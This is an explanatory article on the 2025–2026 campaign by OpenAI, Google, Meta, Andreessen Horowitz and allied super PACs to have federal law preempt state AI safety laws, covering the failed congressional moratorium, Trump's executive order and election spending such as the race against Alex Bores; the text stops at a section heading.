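# AI industry lobbying for federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

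## Federal preemption and the 2025 attempts to block state AI laws

In 2025 several of the largest American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in asking the federal government to override state AI laws. Congress had passed no general AI law, and state legislatures were writing their own, creating what the companies called a patchwork of laws that differed from state to state. Republicans in Congress tried twice that year to block these laws, first with a ten-year ban on enforcing them and then through the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed. In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, though such an order has much less legal force than a statute.

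### What preemption is

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (2019), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, describes two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. Even without such language, preemption is implied when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or when federal rules cover a field so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules.

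Each of these routes starts from a federal law. Without a general federal law on AI, state AI laws had little to conflict with. Federal agencies can also preempt state law through regulations, but only with powers that Congress has given them. Removing state AI laws across the board therefore requires an act of Congress. If that act forbids states to enforce laws on a subject, it blocks enforcement of both existing laws and any passed while the ban lasts.

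Congress also decides how far state laws may differ from a federal rule. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. A federal ceiling forbids states to go beyond the federal rule. The food labeling law of 1990 works as a ceiling. It created the standard nutrition panel on packaged food and barred states from imposing nutrition labeling rules that were not identical to the federal ones, so a manufacturer could print one label for the whole country.

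Trucking is a less clear-cut case. In 1994 Congress barred states from regulating trucking companies' prices, routes and services but let them keep their authority over safety. This left those matters mostly to the market nationwide, because the federal government had given up most of its own control over trucking rates in 1980.

*Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, cites both laws as ordinary preemption, in which a national framework replaces the state ones. It describes preemption with no federal regulation to fill the gap as something Congress "has never really done before". That is slightly overstated. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), which defends the ban, points to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access and put no federal tax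 in its place, though a tax ban is much narrower than a ban on regulating an entire technology.

### The state laws at stake

Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in the United States in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states, though most bills never become law. The bills covered subjects as different as election deepfakes, chatbots for children and software that sets rents. The industry mainly targeted state rules on how developers build and test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, although some companies asked for wider relief in their submissions to the Trump administration.

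California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models, those costing more than $100 million to train, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. Obsolete describes the bill as a likely inspiration for the whole preemption push.

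Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report safety concerns.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the state legislature in June 2025, while U.S. senators were debating the ten-year ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

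A fourth law, passed by Colorado in 2024, deals more with the use of AI than with frontier models. It requires companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was the first state AI law that the federal government challenged in court.

### From a "learning period" to a ten-year ban

The idea of a moratorium appears to have come from Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He argued that Congress should block any new general-purpose AI regulator, rule out licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and preempt state rules that interfered with a national market. He meant the pause to apply to the federal government as well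 as the states, but accepted that states would have to keep authority over some fields, including education, insurance and law enforcement.

The text that reached the House a year later restrained only the states and set no federal rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became one of its main advocates, had argued against roughly this approach in February 2025, when he told a technology conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing", according to Obsolete.

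In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the center of Trump's agenda. The bill was moving under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation with a simple majority rather than the 60 votes an ordinary bill often needs to get past a filibuster.

The first wording, which Hung (2026) quotes, barred states and their subdivisions for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." The last term was broad, covering any software built on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

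The ban would have let states keep enforcing laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI the same as comparable technology without AI. A state could therefore have pursued an AI-assisted scam under its ordinary consumer protection law, but could not have enforced a disclosure requirement that applied only to chatbots. According to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025), the ban would have made it unlawful for California to enforce more than 20 laws from the previous year, and it also threatened 30 pending bills in the state.

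The House passed the whole package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Before the vote, its drafters had exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties and limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the criminal exemption was meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

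### The Senate's version

In the Senate, the moratorium was subject to the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budgetary provisions out of reconciliation bills. A ban on enforcing state laws has almost no direct effect on the federal budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that his 5 June text dropped the outright ban and added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund for extending high-speed internet. States had to pause their AI regulation to be eligible.

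On paper this made the moratorium voluntary, since a state could refuse the money and keep its laws, but the pressure to comply depended on how much money a state could lose. BEAD already held more than $42 billion, and the rewritten text left unclear whether a state that kept its AI laws could also lose its share of that.

The Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules, first found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, a decision that Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) dates to Saturday 21 June. Five days later she reopened her review over the $42 billion. On 27 June she cleared the provision again, on condition that its terms applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

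Cruz declared the issue settled, but Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, disagreed. They had argued in a 26 June memo that courts would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion, and they thought the 30 June version still had this problem. Obsolete read the final wording more narrowly, as putting a state's existing share at risk only if the state accepted some of the new money. Even on that reading, the offer would have been a much stronger incentive for some states than for others. Montana's BEAD allocation equaled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3 percent.

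### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium partly because of her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a deal that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep certain kinds of law, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

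A law on the list was exempt only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition would probably stop the exemption from saving the ELVIS Act, as it was meant to. That law falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate more or less by design. They also expected long litigation, because any company facing enforcement could have gone to court over what counted as an "undue or disproportionate burden".

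The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn told Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", then sponsored the amendment to remove the provision. At 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate Press Gallery (2025) logged a vote of 99 to 1 for removal, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reports, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, that Tillis may have voted that way by mistake.

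The margin is somewhat misleading because Cruz had already given up on the moratorium. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that he suggested a voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted, and that Blackburn asked for a recorded one. Cruz then voted against his own provision. A few days earlier, opponents were still counting votes to see whether they could find four Republicans to join a united Democratic side, so the vote would probably have been far closer had the outcome still been open. Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July without the moratorium.

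### The defense bill

Cruz had pledged to bring the proposal back, and in September he included it in a legislative framework for AI, as noted by the Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank critical of the idea. By 17 November House Republican leaders were reportedly considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to the think tank's report *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, which makes it attractive for measures that might not pass alone. Trump publicly backed the effort that month, demanding "one Federal Standard".

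The attempt to put preemption in the defense bill never came to a vote like the one in July. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill was the wrong place for it and said supporters would look for another. Congress passed the bill without preemption.

### The executive order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the White House published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order directs the federal executive branch. It cannot repeal or suspend state laws, or stop legislatures from passing new ones. Mike Masnick made this point the next day in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), after headlines said Trump had blocked state AI laws.

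What a president can do is direct federal agencies to use the powers they already have. This order directed:

- the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce
- the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to deny the states concerned certain BEAD funds as far as federal law allows
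- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws
- the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, in effect an admission that the other measures could not fully preempt state laws. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The order applied these exemptions only to the proposed bill, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

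In a commentary of 22 June 2026 for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by creating the task force on 9 January. Commerce had published neither its list nor its funding conditions, both due on 11 March. The Federal Communications Commission could not begin until Commerce had finished, and the Federal Trade Commission's statement was more than two months late.

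The task force did get one result, in Colorado. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state's law, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it. State lawmakers then advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one. Jung counts this as a win for the task force, though the government's legal arguments were little tested because the state agreed to a pause at the outset. He also doubts that the method can work widely. Each lawsuit challenges only one law, and in Colorado the department could rely on a company that had already sued.

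In March 2026 the White House returned to Congress with recommendations for a preemption statute. By June the states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum figures reported in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026).

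## What OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz asked for

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz sent written requests to the Trump administration two months before the moratorium appeared in the House. The White House had invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan in February 2025 and accepted them until 15 March. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the government's page for the results, contains 10,068 responses. All four companies wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, but they disagreed about which ones, and most of their requests were narrower than the ten-year ban that followed.

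### OpenAI's exchange

OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals on 13 March under the name of Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. The proposals put preemption first, ahead of export controls, copyright and infrastructure. OpenAI presented preemption as one side of a trade, which it called a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body then responsible for testing advanced models.

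Companies would give the government "learnings and access, where appropriate" by keeping officials informed about the risks and capabilities of new models and working with them at secure federal sites where models could be tested. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence on threats such as cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, an easier route to government contracts, and protection for any information they shared. They would also get protection from liability, including preemption of some state laws.

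OpenAI proposed preemption for "participating companies", which was unusual because a preemption statute normally displaces a state law for everyone the law covers. Read literally, the proposal would have left state law in force for any company that stayed out of the partnership. Companies that joined would have been exempt from binding state rules in exchange for cooperation that OpenAI called "purely voluntary and optional", and the proposal set no minimum for what they had to share. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

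OpenAI began by proposing relief for companies from the "781 and counting" AI bills introduced in the states in 2025. But the only state rules it specifically asked to preempt were those that "focus on frontier model security", and its only example was SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed.

Most state AI bills fell outside the narrow version of the preemption request. In *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, an article for The Verge, Nguyen (2025) reported 893 bills in 48 states by the following week. They covered subjects such as political deception, sexual deepfakes and utilities' use of AI during natural disasters, and some encouraged the use of AI. A sympathetic commentary, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), suggested that preemption could eliminate all the pending bills "instantly", but the narrow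 version would not have done so.

Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told Nguyen that the proposal "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen made the more specific criticism that OpenAI named no national framework to replace the state laws. That criticism is largely right. OpenAI wanted the partnership to coordinate technical standards for testing frontier models, but it did not propose making them mandatory. The company did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment.

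Ball helped draft the AI Action Plan and later published his own proposal for a preemption law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. In 2026 he announced in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was joining the company to build a frontier AI policy team.

### The other requests

In its submission, also dated 13 March, Google (2025) asked for "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". This is broader than OpenAI's request, since a law can affect a model without concerning its security. Google did propose a replacement, a "unified national framework" focused on national security, but gave no details of the rules. It also argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

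Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Obsolete, it also requested "federal preemption of state laws that conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda". This is the loosest wording of the four. It tied preemption to an agenda rather than a law, so the scope of preemption would have depended heavily on what the administration of the day considered pro-innovation.

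Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) distinguished between building AI and using it. Its submission called for a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development", according to Obsolete. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), a summary of the submission, said that the federal government should lead on regulating the market for AI models, while states should police "harmful conduct within their borders".

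The request closest to the later House moratorium came from TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. On 11 March, TechNet (2025) called for a "moratorium on state legislation" that specifically targeted how companies develop frontier models, to last until national standards were in place. The House version was not limited to frontier models or tied to national standards. TechNet also proposed almost the same trade as OpenAI, in which companies would share knowledge and access in exchange for federal rules that would preempt state ones.

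Obsolete found that Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork" without explicitly asking for preemption, and that Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption. But support for it extended well beyond AI developers. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) lists IBM as another company seeking a preemption law, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* adds Uber and JPMorgan Chase. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large American companies, wanted federal AI legislation with "strong preemption", according to Just Security.

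### How two state laws would have fared

The table compares the requests by applying each to two state laws. One is New York's RAISE Act, which sets rules for large frontier developers. The other is a hypothetical but typical deepfake law, which lets people sue anyone who publishes an AI-generated sexual image of them without their consent. None of the requests was a draft bill, so the table shows the most likely reading of each.

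| Proposal | RAISE Act | Deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked for companies in the partnership, in force for the rest | Survives |
| Google | Blocked | Survives if it applies only to people who publish the images; duties on model developers would be at risk |
| Meta | Probably blocked | Depends on the administration's view of it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Probably blocked | Survives |
| TechNet | Blocked until national standards exist | Survives |
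| Moratorium as passed by the House | Blocked for ten years | Probably blocked, unless it carries criminal penalties or covers fakes made without AI on the same terms |
| Moratorium after the Blackburn deal | Blocked for five years if New York takes the federal money | On the list of exemptions, but open to challenge as an "undue or disproportionate burden" |

Every proposal threatens the RAISE Act, because the companies most wanted to stop rules for developers of frontier models. The deepfake law is safe under most of their requests and seriously threatened only by the moratorium, which helps explain why the moratorium met such wide opposition. According to Obsolete, 40 state attorneys general warned that the moratorium would nullify state protections against explicit deepfakes, AI phone scams and software that sets rents. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had not asked to block such laws in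 their submissions.

### The industry's case

The companies' best argument is that a strict rule in one large state tends to become the rule everywhere. A developer usually trains a model once and offers it across the country. It can adapt some features to local law, but it cannot easily train or test the model in 50 different ways. Nguyen made this argument about SB 1047, which would have covered any frontier lab doing business in California and so, in effect, every such lab in the country. People in other states would have been subject to a law written by legislators they had not elected.

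In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) compares AI policy to the space race, in which Texas and California did not set national policy. He argues that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce precisely to prevent this kind of problem. Congress used that power in telecommunications, he notes, where national rules gave companies a single market to grow in.

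Perault's second argument is that a patchwork of state laws would be harder on startups than on large platforms. A large platform may have hundreds of lawyers and can assign engineers to change a product for one state. A startup may have no full-time lawyer and has to take engineers off the product to work on compliance. Perault accepts that a patchwork would be costly for large platforms, but thinks they could generally manage it. By this reasoning, startups needed preemption more than OpenAI, Google and Meta, which were all asking for it.

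The third argument is competition with China, which gained force after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that offers its model as a free download can largely ignore a rule its American competitors have to follow. Perault warned that if compliance slowed American developers, users would get their AI from other countries.

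Ramaswamy and his colleagues still wanted regulators to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection when people use AI to do harm, and lawmakers to fill any gaps they found. They pointed out that the law already treats computers this way: no law dictates how to build one, but plenty of laws punish people who use one to do harm.

### Lobbying for the moratorium

Once the moratorium was in the budget bill, some companies backed it openly and others through intermediaries. American Edge, an advocacy group that had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on television and digital advertisements supporting the moratorium. Its recent advertisements featured American manufacturers who use AI, one of whom warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Obsolete also cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist acting for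 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium. This went well beyond Microsoft's submission three months earlier.

OpenAI's leaders argued for preemption in public. Lehane supported it in a LinkedIn post in June. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had urged Congress in 2023 to regulate AI. At a Senate hearing two years later, he told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine us figuring out how to comply" with 50 sets of rules, a remark quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Don't Trust Trump, Don't Trust Big Tech*. On the podcast Hard Fork, he said that some regulation was still necessary, but that a patchwork "would probably be a real mess". These remarks show support for a single national standard, but are weaker evidence that he wanted a ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them.

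Accounts differ on who pushed hardest for the moratorium, and much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that it was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz rather than the big technology companies, which all wanted it but thought that asking for it directly would look greedy. An unnamed consultant to groups fighting the moratorium attributed it to a coordinated effort by technology companies that faced bills in several states. The consultant called Meta and Andreessen Horowitz the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety rules, and described OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as "pretty tame". Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that lobbied against the moratorium, said on the record that preemption was an "industry priority" and that Andreessen Horowitz and other technology lobbyists were "certainly pushing" it.

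The public documents give each side some support. Perault wrote favorably about a temporary moratorium on 4 February 2025, three months before the House text appeared, so Andreessen Horowitz was early. But he took the idea from a bipartisan House task force, which had discussed it in its report on AI. TechNet, which represented most of the big companies, also asked for a moratorium in March. The idea is unlikely to have surprised those companies, though its final breadth may have.

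Spending on preemption is even harder to trace. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies report their total lobbying spending each quarter and list the issues and bills involved, but they do not have to say how much they spent on each. A company that lobbied on preemption, copyright and chip exports in the same quarter can report one total for all three. Advertising aimed at the public, such as the American Edge campaign, is generally not included in these reports.

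State figures have similar limits. Meta spent $518,000 lobbying against some technology bills in California in the spring of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills*. CalMatters estimated that technology companies as a whole spent about $40 million on lobbying in California that year, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy*. Neither figure separates out spending on AI or on preemption.

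The campaign continued after the Senate vote. By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to stop state AI rules, after five states had passed significant AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

### How the positions moved

OpenAI changed its approach most clearly. In May 2026 Gizmodo, citing Politico, described a state-by-state campaign that Lehane called "reverse federalism". Because Congress had not set a national standard, OpenAI would encourage large states to pass similar laws until those laws became a national standard in practice. It had eventually endorsed California's SB 53 and was now backing an Illinois bill that would require audits of frontier developers. Anthropic supported a competing bill in Illinois.

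In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called for states to adopt the same requirements: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He argued that any state that went much beyond these risked creating a patchwork again, and that states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. So OpenAI now accepted state regulation of frontier models if the states agreed with one another and stayed within those limits.

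OpenAI still wanted preemption in June 2026, when it published a federal blueprint that called for overriding "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. This was similar to what it had wanted to preempt in March 2025. The main change was that, in return, the blueprint proposed audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protections instead of a voluntary partnership. Lehane described these as "clear requirements" for developers of the most capable models.

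That answers much of Nguyen's criticism, at least on paper. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption "far more fully" than the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds for covering models, or the institutions that would assess them. If Congress adopted the blueprint in that form, it could preempt state laws before the federal system was ready to replace them.

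In September OpenAI went further at the state level and asked California to toughen an AI law the company had once fought (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Stan argues that OpenAI's state and federal positions are consistent if its goal is to influence who writes the rules. The record since 2025 fits that reading, but it also fits a simpler one, that OpenAI turned to the states because its first choice had failed in Congress. Lehane wrote that a national framework would serve the country best.

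Andreessen Horowitz also became more specific in December 2025, when it published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The *Roadmap* proposed that Congress regulate model development while states kept their power over harmful uses, including in consumer protection, children's safety and mental health. It also proposed a national transparency standard that would require developers of base models to disclose who built a model, when it was released, what period its training data covered, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of service. The list omits risk assessments and incident reports, which are the core of the California and New York laws. A federal law like this would therefore replace those duties with disclosure of basic product information, although the firm also suggested that a federal office could test models for national security risks.

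Google has proposed a body called FARO to develop safety standards for frontier models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests that FARO could check whether companies have security practices and incident response plans before they release such models. The proposal is far more concrete than the "unified national framework" in Google's 2025 submission.

After the moratorium failed, Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars fighting state AI bills, PYMNTS reported.

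## Leading the Future and election spending for preemption

Leading the Future ran the largest election campaign for preemption. This network of political committees launched in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill. Its main backers were the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main committee is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The network's best-known target, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June 2026, but the network did poorly in the close races of November.

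### The network and its aims

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead the network. Moffatt is a Republican consultant who worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. At the launch they warned that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York and California were then close to enacting their laws for frontier developers.

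The network has a separate super PAC for each party, with American Mission supporting Republicans and Think Big supporting Democrats. Its main goal is to elect members of both parties who favor federal AI policy over a state-by-state approach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This goal leaves room for some regulation. The three Democrats the network endorsed in May 2026 had all said that AI needed rules, and Vlasto spoke of a "strong and smart national regulatory framework". The network also spent $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, the moratorium's advocate in the House.

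A third affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that runs policy ads and does not have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would spend at least $10 million by spring 2026 on ads promoting a uniform national approach, and that it seemed ready to target politicians who wanted state rules. In June 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked several fake social media accounts to Build American AI. One posed as an AI critic and posted pro-China views and memes promoting violence to stop AI. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

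### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose largest donors include Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a very large reserve, spending it against candidates who want stricter rules, and supporting actual or potential allies in both parties. In 2024, Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic.

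A few such defeats can influence politicians the group never spends money against, because they know they could be next. Supporting both parties also makes sense for preemption, since a bill would probably need votes from both to get past a Senate filibuster. The two groups also share people. Vlasto has been a Fairshake spokesman, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane helped launch Fairshake.

### Donors, pledges and receipts

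The largest gifts in the network's election filings were $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Other supporters include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway.

The network claimed $125 million for 2025, but the super PAC's January 2026 filing showed only about $50 million received. A filing covers a single committee and counts money once it arrives, while an announced total can include pledges and money that affiliates raise.

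Both probably explain part of the gap. By April, the announced total for the whole network had grown by about $15 million, to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PAC alone had received $25 million in the first quarter, so roughly $10 million of that had probably already been counted in the 2025 total as pledges. Build American AI could account for most of the remaining gap of about $65 million, since it held about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

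Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the super PAC transferred $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter. Adding up the receipts in all three committees' filings would also count that $20 million twice.

News reports often call the network "OpenAI-linked", although Brockman's donation was personal. The donation was not fully separate from OpenAI, because Lehane advised Brockman on his political spending and Brockman described that spending as serving OpenAI's mission. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the network at its launch. In October 2026, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

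Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. This fits the company's plan to fight AI bills in the legislatures where they begin. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that by August 2026 committees on both sides of the regulation debate were putting large sums into state races.

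### The complaint about Delaware companies

It is also largely unclear from the filings who received much of the network's money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. That is nearly as much as the $34.8 million the network had reported spending on federal races by 26 October. American Mission used Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big used Lantern Production Consultants.

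Super PACs have to report whom they pay, which normally lets the public see which firms make and place their advertisements. Paying a shell company that passes the money on hides those firms. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter campaign finance rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission in May 2026 that the committees had evaded the disclosure rules in this way. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

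The Campaign Legal Center also criticizes AI election money in general. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. That total includes money from donors on both sides of the argument over regulation.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger AI safeguards and is structured much like Leading the Future. Within the network, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Public First Action campaigns on policy. The nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according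 to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Anthropic has given Public First Action a total of $40 million, equal to half of that $80 million, through donations of $20 million in February 2026 and $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) wrote that both donations were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action disclosed this limit at first, and many news reports assumed that the money would pay for the network's super PACs, as Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* pointed out.

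The limit matters legally but perhaps less in practice, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to Public First, according to Sledge. His money is separate from the company's, as Brockman's is from OpenAI's, but Anthropic openly funds the network's nonprofit as a company.

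### The Bores race

The biggest contest between the two networks was over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running to replace the retiring Representative Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Bores had co-authored the RAISE Act, the kind of state law Leading the Future wanted Congress to override. If he won, he would be able to vote on preemption himself. Legislators in other states would see from his defeat that writing such a law could hurt their political careers.

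By 19 February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the June primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him. Sataua puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, though Sledge's combined figure of $21.3 million for the two networks implies closer to $13 million. By either figure, Public First far outspent Leading the Future. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

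Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Leading the Future had kept one supporter of state AI regulation out of Congress but probably got another in his place.

Bores's allies argued that the attacks had backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Some of that rise could also have come from the millions Public First spent. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

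When asked about the result, Vlasto said the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". He did not claim the result as a vote for preemption.

### A quiet general election

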